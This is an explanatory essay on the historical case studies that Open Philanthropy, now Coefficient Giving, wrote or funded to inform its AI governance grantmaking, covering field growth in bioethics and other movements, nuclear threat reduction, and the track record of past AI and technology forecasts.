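# Open Philanthropy's historical case studies for AI governance

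## Why an AI funder studied history

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large American funder that has supported work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence since 2015. Over about a decade, it wrote and funded historical research relevant to AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI and how it affects society. The research covers how young fields and movements grew, how accurate past forecasts were, and how safety standards arose in other industries. Much of it relies on historical analogues, which are past cases that resemble the present problem in specified ways.

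### The funder and its AI governance programme

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. By then, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, for causes including malaria vaccines and farm animal welfare (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI was an early and speculative one of these causes. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that few philanthropists worked on AI in 2015. They write that in 2016 the funder put at least a 10% chance on "transformative AI", its term for AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arriving within 20 years.

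Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote several of the historical studies, also runs the AI governance grantmaking. He joined in 2015 after serving as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and first worked as a research analyst on topics including forecasting and global catastrophic risks, according to his Coefficient Giving staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*. His remit recently narrowed when Caleb Watney took over American AI policy, and his team is now called "AI Governance & International Policy", according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser's double role makes the studies' influence harder to trace, since a grantmaker can act on his own research without recording that he did.

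The fullest public statement of what the programme was for is Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in 2020. It gives four priorities:

- research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could have transformative effects, and which nearer aims would improve the outcome;
- research and advocacy for the few aims the funder had already come to favour, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems;
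- field-building, which means paying for people, institutions and networks so that a young area of work grows, for example through scholarships and career advice;
- training and advice for governments, companies and others who may have to make the decisions.

A footnote lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020. Muehlhauser guessed that 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance, while the rest also supported other work by the same recipients. The programme's interests have since become more specific. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on January 25, 2026, invited work in six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis.

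### Sign uncertainty

A shortage of clearly worthwhile goals held the programme back in 2020. Muehlhauser wrote of "intermediate goals", such as passing a regulation, which a funder pursues because it expects them to improve the eventual outcome. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might bring economic growth and so make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. Besides the usual doubt about whether a funder can reach a goal, Muehlhauser doubted whether reaching it would do good or harm, which he called "sign uncertainty". He had no concrete list of intermediate goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing.

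A footnote to the account works out the cost. Take a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that 20 of those 60 percentage points belong to a large harm, worth −100 units. The expected value becomes

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

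or one unit for every $50,000. Both sets of figures are Muehlhauser's illustration and describe no actual grant. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, yet it has lost half its value, and that can be enough to put it below the funder's threshold. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a few great successes pay for many failures. Such an approach can absorb a good many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. Muehlhauser added that he had met sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, technical research on AI among them.

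He did not take the sum further, but it also puts a rough upper limit on the value of research. If a study could show beforehand whether the second grant would backfire, the funder would withhold the grant in that one case in five, and the expected benefit would return to 40 units. Perfect foresight of harm would be worth 20 units, as much as the grant itself. Historical research can't predict harm nearly that well, and a confident misreading could steer money towards the harmful goal. Still, the sum explains why a funder in this position might spend on research before advocacy.

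It is less obvious why the research should be historical, and the 2020 account does not explain it. The funder probably reasoned that researchers can look up how earlier attempts to regulate a technology or build a field turned out, but cannot yet observe how AI policies turn out over decades. The recent call for proposals provides some direct evidence of this reasoning, since it listed "historical case studies of past efforts to manage dangerous or fast-moving technology" among the research the funder might support.

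### The Nunn-Lugar example

The 2020 account opens with the start of the Soviet Union's breakup in 1991, when the country had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities, many of them facing financial hardship. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on preventing proliferation. The task force produced a report by Ash Carter and others on controlling the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for the authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar built a consensus in the Senate within about three to four weeks.

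The result was the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, usually known as Nunn-Lugar, which gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and technical help to decommission their stockpiles and secure what remained. By 2013 it had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,616 warheads, 926 intercontinental ballistic missiles and 498 missile sites. This precedent is very attractive to a philanthropist because a fairly small outlay on research and a well-timed briefing led to a large reduction in a catastrophic risk.

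It is unclear how much of this the foundations caused. In a footnote, Muehlhauser quotes a book by Carter and William Perry, according to which Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. Carter then stayed behind with the staff to draft the law. The report may therefore have hastened and improved a programme that was coming in some form anyway. That would still be a good return on a research grant, though a smaller one than it first appears.

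Muehlhauser offered the case only as an example of technology governance greatly reducing a catastrophic risk. He did not suggest that the risks of AI resemble those of stray nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. He wrote that such stories "help inspire and inform" the funder's grantmaking, so this use of history is documented, though loose. The case supports the belief that governance can be worth a great deal of money, but it doesn't show which intermediate goal to pursue.

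### The forerunner at MIRI

Muehlhauser had tried a more systematic use of historical cases before he joined the funder. In 2013, while he led MIRI, the institute asked Jonah Sinick to examine how well policy-makers had handled past events that partly resembled the future invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. MIRI published the findings as *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*. To guard against selective reporting, it had committed in advance to publishing the whole email exchange behind them.

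The study began with six features that MIRI expected the arrival of AGI to have. On this view, a past case that largely shared those features would help show how policy-makers would cope with AGI. The table lists the six features and how well two of the cases matched them.

| Expected feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time | Good match: crises recur, but each is unexpected | No match: the disease was thousands of years old |
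| The world may have very little experience with it | Partial: new in degree, not in kind | Partial: nobody had eradicated a disease, but several nations had eliminated smallpox at home |
| A good outcome may require solving a hard problem of global coordination | Fairly good match, though the problem was national | The coordination problem was hard, but of a different sort |
| Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Sinick had not gone deep enough to judge | Partial: most of the effort came before the campaign's announcement |
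| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Weak: reputations were at stake, but hardly anyone's life | Countries free of smallpox wanted to stop paying for vaccination |
| A bad outcome would be a global disaster, a good one a global benefit | Smaller in scale, but closer than the other risks examined | About 2 million people a year were dying by 1966 |

Sinick found the financial crisis the most informative case. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many powerful ones, yet powerful people failed to foresee it and coordinate to prevent it. He thought the reasons might also apply to AI. Leading figures had been overconfident and had neglected unlikely disasters, as when officials ignored Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so everyone could leave them to somebody else. He concluded that the crisis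 was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with AI.

MIRI rated climate change, the example many people would think of first, poorly as an analogy. Its harms fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less personal reason to act than if their own lives were in danger, and MIRI judged the expected damage to be very small compared with that from AI. Global cooperation eradicated smallpox, but MIRI found that case only somewhat analogous and not especially relevant to the question.

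MIRI published after looking at only a few cases and acknowledged that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick based his view of the financial crisis on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder. On chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, he had summarised the first hundred pages of another, and on the Cuban missile crisis he offered what MIRI called a guess. The gap on chlorofluorocarbons matters because MIRI thought the case might show policy-makers solving a global risk with surprising speed. Studying a failure closely and a likely success only briefly will tend to make policy-makers look worse than they are.

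A deeper problem, which more reading would not have fixed, is that the criteria depend on assumptions about the future. Five of the six are predictions about AGI, and the other assumes that policy-makers will see their own interest in the problem. Someone who expects gradual progress with plenty of warning would write a different list and find different cases relevant. The method makes the grounds of a comparison explicit, so a critic can challenge them one at a time, but it cannot establish that they are the right grounds.

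In 2015, Katja Grace, also writing for MIRI, studied a single case in much more depth. Her report examined whether the physicist Leó Szilárd had really foreseen nuclear weapons and acted successfully to reduce the danger. According to *New report*, MIRI's announcement of the study, Szilárd made several important, correct predictions and probably slowed the German bomb project in expectation, but that project was far behind for unrelated reasons. The announcement also says that the committee President Roosevelt set up after Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted him does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work.

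### Where the later studies came from

Open Philanthropy's subsequent research began for different reasons, which affects what we can infer from each study about the funder's intentions. Some of it was done with AI in mind from the start, including Muehlhauser's 2016 study of past AI forecasts and the later case studies of safety standards in other industries. These studies show at least that the funder wanted an answer to a question about AI.

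Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank Rethink Priorities a $612,185 contract for research on AI governance, and said the results might help inform its AI policy grantmaking strategy. Its description of the contract mentions no historical project. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities ran a survey for Open Philanthropy, possibly under that contract. It asked 229 people with knowledge of the field about topics including 53 possible intermediate goals, and received 107 responses. Two years after Muehlhauser's account, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. Surveying experts was one of several ways, along with studying history, to address that problem.

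A second body of work grew out of a general interest in what philanthropy can achieve. *An Update on Open Philanthropy's History of Philanthropy Project* (Soskis 2015) traces it to GiveWell, which reasoned that donors who want to know what might work should look at what has worked before. The commissioned cases listed in Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* include health care for homeless people, drug safety legislation and the passage of the Affordable Care Act, none of which concerns AI. A $265,833 grant to the Urban Institute, which Good Ventures describes, paid for a further series written mainly by Benjamin Soskis. Muehlhauser (2017) also introduced *Some case studies in early field growth*, a report on how young fields grow that bears closely on AI governance, as part of this history of philanthropy research. Applying it to AI is therefore a further step that needs its own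 evidence.

Independent grantees produced the remaining work, which has the weakest link to the funder. The 2020 list of grants includes AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, and the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), which RAND published later, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and other technologies. But the RAND grant on the 2020 list was for work by another researcher, Andrew Lohn, so it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for Vermeer's comparison or acted on its findings.

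## How new fields and movements grew

Muehlhauser presented *Some case studies in early field growth* (April 2017) as research on the history of philanthropy, but he chose the cases with AI in mind. He explained that AI risk was the area where Open Philanthropy was most likely to apply the lessons soon. He looked for fields that had accessible and helpful histories and that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as he saw it in mid-2016, when few people worked on it.

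He drew his candidates from earlier bibliographies, *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He then read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields much more quickly, and warned that his impressions of those were even more likely to be mistaken. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on one of them, the conservative legal movement.

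### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics, which they mostly understood as competently doing what was best for the patient. Then heart transplants raised new questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which researchers left Black men untreated to observe the disease. The profession generally regarded ethical analysis as a distraction from practising medicine. Theologians and philosophers took up the work full-time and began to call themselves bioethicists.

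Many doctors also objected to outsiders studying medical ethics. In 1968, Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed commission to study the ethics of new medical techniques. Christiaan Barnard, the surgeon who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told the senators they were "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts", according to testimony reproduced in the notes to Open Philanthropy's report. His former teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help.

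When government commissions and courts took up these questions in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already done enough work to be seen as the experts. They had a large and lasting influence on early laws and rulings. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, was the main author of the *Belmont Report*, a federal commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects. At the same time, he and James Childress were writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard textbook.

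Medical education changed just as quickly. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that answered required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. The old curriculum had created no market for ethics textbooks, so teachers used what the bioethicists had written, and new doctors learned to think in the bioethicists' terms.

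Muehlhauser estimated that early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, which was founded in 1969. The center hired researchers, ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started the field's leading journal. Its founders had expected a staff of four or five at full strength, but it had 15 by the end of the 1970s. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In Muehlhauser's view, the funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much their funding achieved.

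Muehlhauser could not determine how much difference the philanthropists had made. His impression was that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them, but he found it hard to be sure. Two historians of the field whom he cites, Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, think it "highly likely" that bioethics would have failed at the outset without its early funding. However, they count federal money along with private grants, and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a government agency, was a major early supporter. Muehlhauser also could not tell whether the foundations had shaped the work or simply paid for what scholars proposed. He noted that many of the early funders and grantees were still alive and could be asked.

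The best evidence for why bioethics grew in the United States is a comparison with Europe in Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013), which Muehlhauser quotes at length. European doctors faced the same disruptive technologies, but their professional societies kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. The American Medical Association, by contrast, had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903. If Baker is right, the $10–20 million achieved so much because no professional society was exercising that authority. A funder who spent the same sum where an established profession was defending its control of a field might achieve much less.

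Muehlhauser also left open whether the change was good. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical capabilities, and critics of the field think it has served patients badly. The case is good evidence that modest funding can help change who has authority over a technology. It is less reassuring for a funder worried about whether its work will do good or harm, since the early laws and rulings still have an outsized effect, for better or worse.

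### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of the fields in the study hardly grew. One was cryonics, the freezing of people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. The other was molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny "assemblers" that would build objects atom by atom. A 2003 American law allocated $3.7 billion to molecular-scale research but earmarked none of it for Drexler's programme.

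Muehlhauser noticed that the two fields had antagonized established scientists in similar ways. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of the neighbouring sciences, cryobiology and chemistry. Scientists in those disciplines resented the publicity, which some wrongly suspected had brought in a lot of money, and then worked to keep the newcomers out. According to Mike Darwin, himself a cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

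Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the quarrels had made much difference. He allowed that the doubtful feasibility of both ideas might fully explain their slow growth. It could even have caused the quarrels, since scientists have good reason to keep their distance from claims they believe are false. The study includes no field with equally doubtful science but better relations with its neighbours, so it can't separate the two explanations. If the quarrels did slow growth, the lesson might apply to AI risk, a young field whose natural recruits were machine learning researchers, many of whom doubted its claims. It would suggest doing technical work first and treating neighbouring fields with respect.

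Philanthropists largely kept both fields going for decades, so money alone was not enough. However, the study does not show how much these donors gave or how closely their methods matched those of the successful funders.

### Neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement

The history of neoliberalism appeals to people with long-term plans. In 1938, when central planning was in favour, 26 scholars and thinkers met to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. Friedrich Hayek later persuaded thinkers and donors to cultivate academics, journalists and think tanks over decades instead of seeking quick political victories. When stagflation discredited the prevailing Keynesian economics in the 1970s, neoliberals already had a worked-out alternative and many adherents. By 1980, neoliberalism was the dominant economic worldview in the United States and Britain.

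Muehlhauser found this account roughly accurate but thought it gave too little weight to luck and, above all, to business. Neoliberal policies could be expected to benefit large companies and wealthy people, who were unusually able to pay to spread the ideas. That was perhaps the biggest reason the movement succeeded. A cause without such backers might follow Hayek's plan faithfully and still fail. This seriously limits how far the case applies to AI governance, where some of the policies a funder might favour would restrict the richest companies in the industry.

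For the conservative legal movement, Muehlhauser relied mainly on *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he found perhaps the most impressive of the histories he had consulted. One branch of the movement, the economic analysis of law, succeeded early. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, ran economics seminars for law professors and federal judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Conservative foundations, led by the John M. Olin Foundation, gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989 to establish the field in universities.

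Conservative public-interest law firms did badly at first. They organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention favoured their own companies. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz diagnosed these problems and urged the movement to specialise by issue, rely less on business, compete in the universities and accept a long intellectual struggle. By the 1990s, many conservative foundations had moved their money to groups that worked this way, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers. The next generation of firms took significant cases to the Supreme Court and won some.

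This case is more informative than the others because it includes both a failure and a success. The movement and many of its donors stayed the same while the strategy changed, though the political climate also changed. Its lesson is also harder to apply than a list of things to fund. Teles warned against copying the Federalist Society, which suited the weaknesses of conservatives at the time, and recommended that donors make varied bets and learn from the results.

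### How far the conclusions hold

Muehlhauser (2017) drew two general conclusions in *New Report on Early Field Growth*. First, people have already tried most of the "obvious" ways to build a field, and these often work. Academic subjects have used methods such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, while advocacy movements have used student clubs and popular media. Second, fields differ greatly in who paid for them, how actively the funders directed the work, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

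Muehlhauser's typical example of the first conclusion is American geriatrics. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research centres, curricula and similar work. Some grants had disappointing results, but the strategy basically worked, though he found it hard to judge how efficiently the foundation had spent the money. Environmentalism and animal advocacy illustrate the second conclusion, since both grew mainly through many small donors, and much of their work brought those donors no material benefit.

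The word "often" in the first conclusion implies a success rate that the study cannot establish. Historians tend to write books about fields that flourished, and Muehlhauser favoured cases with good books. Suppose, for illustration, that funders had tried the same methods on 100 young fields and 20 had flourished. If historians covered 15 of the successes and only two of the failures, a reader of all 17 histories would see the methods work 88% of the time, when the true rate was 20%. Including cryonics and nanotechnology doesn't correct this bias, because they are failures famous enough to have histories. A better test would take every field or movement that a few foundations tried to build in a given decade and trace what happened to each.

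The funder's wider history project has the same weakness by design. Coefficient Giving recalls that it found surprisingly little research on what had made other funders' work succeed, so it commissioned historians to analyse "major philanthropic success stories". Such studies can show that philanthropy sometimes achieves a great deal, and how, but a funder can't use them to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

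The two conclusions are also in tension. The more a field owes its success to scandals, economic crises or an inattentive medical profession, the less that success shows about the effect of workshops and fellowships. This leaves a weaker claim, that the usual methods have accompanied several large successes and that no secret alternative is known. That is still useful to a new funder, who can focus on hiring and grantmaking instead of looking for a clever trick.

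### The Pugwash and nuclear threat reduction histories

The historian Paul Rubinson wrote two nuclear studies for the same project, both closer to catastrophic risk than most of its subjects. Coefficient Giving's list of commissioned work also includes studies of marriage equality, student movements and conservative philanthropy in higher education. Rubinson wrote the first nuclear study under the Urban Institute grant. Muehlhauser was one of the two grant investigators, according to Open Philanthropy. The grant was to pay for about six to eight studies, and the funder hoped the institute would eventually produce them with little help.

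That first study is a literature review on the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear disarmament informally. Karnofsky (2019) summarised it in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* while leading Open Philanthropy. He thought it made a fairly strong case that the conferences had influenced the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. People closely involved in negotiating each treaty had credited Pugwash. Mikhail Gorbachev also told Joseph Rotblat, who led the movement, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. These people were well placed to judge, though Gorbachev's remark should carry somewhat less weight because it was a compliment to the movement's leader.

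Most of the money was philanthropic, and there was never enough of it. The American branch estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, or roughly $410,000 in 2019 dollars, but in most years it had only about half its estimated needs. Its first patron, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, required that the first meeting take place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where he had a lodge. Anticommunists later attacked the scientists over his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The scientists eventually dropped Eaton as a sponsor and struggled to replace him until the Ford Foundation began to give substantial support in the mid-1960s.

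If the claims hold, very little money helped to reduce a very large risk. Karnofsky cautioned that a literature review does not examine the evidence for impact in as much detail as a full case study would, and that similar bargains may no longer exist. Philanthropists were giving far more by 2019, and he doubted that leading scientists holding such influential meetings would still have trouble finding $500,000 a year.

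Rubinson's second study concerns philanthropy's role in nuclear nonproliferation and threat reduction, which Coefficient Giving counts among the success stories. Soskis had already reviewed the origins of Nunn-Lugar in 2013, and in Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* he wrote that foundation-funded research played a significant part in winning senators over. When people on an online forum later discussed a possible funding gap in nuclear security, Soskis referred them to the newer study.

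### What use the funder and others made of the work

No known grant page cites the 2017 report as a reason for an AI grant. The funder, Coefficient Giving, writes that its historical research "continues to inform our approach" by showing how funders took calculated risks, built fields and persisted for many years, but it does not name any decision that the research changed.

The later grantmaking is consistent with the report. Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance work included field-building among its priorities, and the funder has since paid for research fellowships, courses, university groups and events. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a Coefficient Giving staff member argues that such work has been, and remains, extremely impactful. Muehlhauser wrote the report and went on to run the AI governance programme, so it is plausible that the report had some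 influence on the grantmaking.

But the fit is weak evidence that the report changed anything. Its main finding supported the obvious methods, so a grantmaker who had not read it would probably have funded much the same things. Open Philanthropy had also started supporting AI work in 2015, before Muehlhauser chose his cases. Better evidence would be a grant that applied one of the less obvious lessons, such as putting technical work before publicity, and a record of why the funder made it.

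The few readers who left comments online liked the report. One regularly returned to it when thinking about movement-building or grants and praised its thorough research, though Muehlhauser had not claimed that most of the cases were thoroughly researched. Another particularly enjoyed the account of how bioethicists had shaped medicine.

Later writing on AI safety partly tests the ideas. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a recent review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in AI that followed advanced language models, but argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate effort. Its main evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path.

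This evidence is more direct than anything in the 2017 cases, but it also has a selection problem, though a different one. The survey covered people who had joined the field, so it leaves out those who attended the same courses and went elsewhere, and it cannot show how many respondents would have joined anyway. 80,000 Hours also has a stake in the answer because Coefficient Giving funds it.

Other recent writers focus more on what kind of field the money built. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Bioethics had also faced the choice of whether to work within universities. John D. Rockefeller III advised the founders of the Hastings Center to stay out of them, and they did, while the Kennedy Institute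 developed inside one. The 2017 report does not examine which arrangement served bioethics better.

On October 30, 2025, Drexler, whose own field was one of Muehlhauser's cautionary cases, contributed to the discussion *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* He complained that people studying AI safety had adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism" and mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities. He was objecting to the ideas the field took up as it grew. A funder could follow every lesson about workshops and fellowships and still help spread a mistaken idea.

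## What past forecasts can teach

A funder that helps build a field around advanced AI is also making a guess about when such AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy had heard the argument that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so current forecasts are probably too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) tested this argument in a short study meant to improve the funder's thinking about AI timelines. He was interested in high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), his label for AI that roughly matches human ability across tasks. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions.

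### How far people over-hyped AI

AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some predictions from that period were as bold as their reputation suggests. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing ever better machines in about 1978. In 1967, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

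Other famous examples are weaker. In 1960, Herbert Simon, another pioneer, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubted that Simon was predicting HLMI. These exceptions only partly support that doubt. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep those jobs even if machines did all of them better.

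A 1970 article in *Life* magazine is a much worse source. In it, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's actual view in 1970 remains uncertain. He later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981.

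A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years. Most of them did not share the boldest timetables. But 59% expected computers to reach that level by 2022, so the survey is not evidence that the field avoided over-optimism.

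After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. One configured orders for new computers and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers were already worried about exaggeration, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues about what might follow.

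The argument from repeated hype is therefore much weaker. There was one wave of optimism about human-level AI, followed by a boom in something else. A single failure is some reason for caution, but it isn't enough to show a regular error that forecasters should correct for.

Counting old forecasts does not rescue the argument. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published predictions and found that three groups accounted for about 70% of them:

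- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971;
- 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s;
- 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, held in 2011 and 2012.

That leaves 19 others, although the study gives the figure as 29. Eighteen forecasts from people who talk to each other constantly are not independent. The search was also lopsided, because contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection and could most easily find predictions from circles close to the institute. Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI, thought people from the machine learning community might have found quite different ones.

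### Whether anyone could have known

Funders have reason to ask whether a careful outsider could have seen through the early optimism about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser judged the report largely correct about the approaches of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected little from a critic who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and those who did often misrepresented it.

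Some scientists were sceptical too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. At the same event, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Pierce said he was no expert on computers, but he answered McCarthy point by point and did not change his mind.

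Muehlhauser guessed that he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. This is encouraging for a funder with research staff, but he recognised that he could not test the guess, because he read Dreyfus already knowing what had happened over the next 50 years. The guess also concerns a single case in which the sceptics were right, and a funder that learned from it to trust well-argued scepticism about AI would have done badly in the 2020s.

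### Seven obstacles

The question of AI timelines led to a more general one, whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead. In a companion piece, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, had begun to examine the record of long-range forecasting to inform the funder's long-term and hits-based giving. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reported that past forecasting exercises had taught him little of value, for seven reasons:

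- Many forecasts are too vague for anyone to judge.
- The facts needed to check a precise forecast may be missing, or sources may disagree about them.
- Forecasters seldom say how confident they are in numbers.
- There is usually no simple baseline for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts were hard.
- Forecasters often had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate.
- Very few studies can show what caused one set of forecasts to be better than another.
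- Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts a grantmaker needs.

A 1972 forecast that "the CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is too vague to check because it doesn't define "reliable". Even a clear forecast is hard to score without a probability. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%.

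These obstacles affect both people who think long-range forecasting works and people who think it hopeless. Each side can list prescient or absurd predictions to support its view, but such lists don't show how often forecasters succeed.

### A scored sample of old forecasts

To get a better answer, Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, whose earlier work on technology forecasts had an unusually transparent method. The study was preregistered, meaning its plan was made public in advance. Muehlhauser picked 17 documents that seemed, on a quick skim, to contain serious forecasts. They included *Limits to Growth*, NASA's outlooks for space and the first assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. One of the 17 turned out to contain no original forecasts.

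Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16, of which 761 were clear enough to assess. The team could verify 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate, at about 18%.

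Mullins then dropped 12 extreme misses, grouped the remaining 423 forecasts by method, and compared each group's success rate with that of a random guess, which the study put at 21%.

| Method | Successes | Success rate | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 78 | 49% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 36 | 42% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% | 4 |
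| Asking experts | 10 of 58 | 17% | 1 |
| Analysis of other sources | 1 of 8 | 13% | 1 |
| Several methods together | 7 of 7 | 100% | 1 |

The study's headline finding was that every method beats an uninformed guess, but in its table, asking experts and analysing other sources both scored below 21%, which is worse than guessing. The mistake lies in the statistical test, which checked whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. Mullins found that none was and concluded that all of them were better, but the test result doesn't show that.

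The ranking of methods is also uncertain. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA document. The ranking may reflect those two documents, or the difficulty of their subjects, more than the methods.

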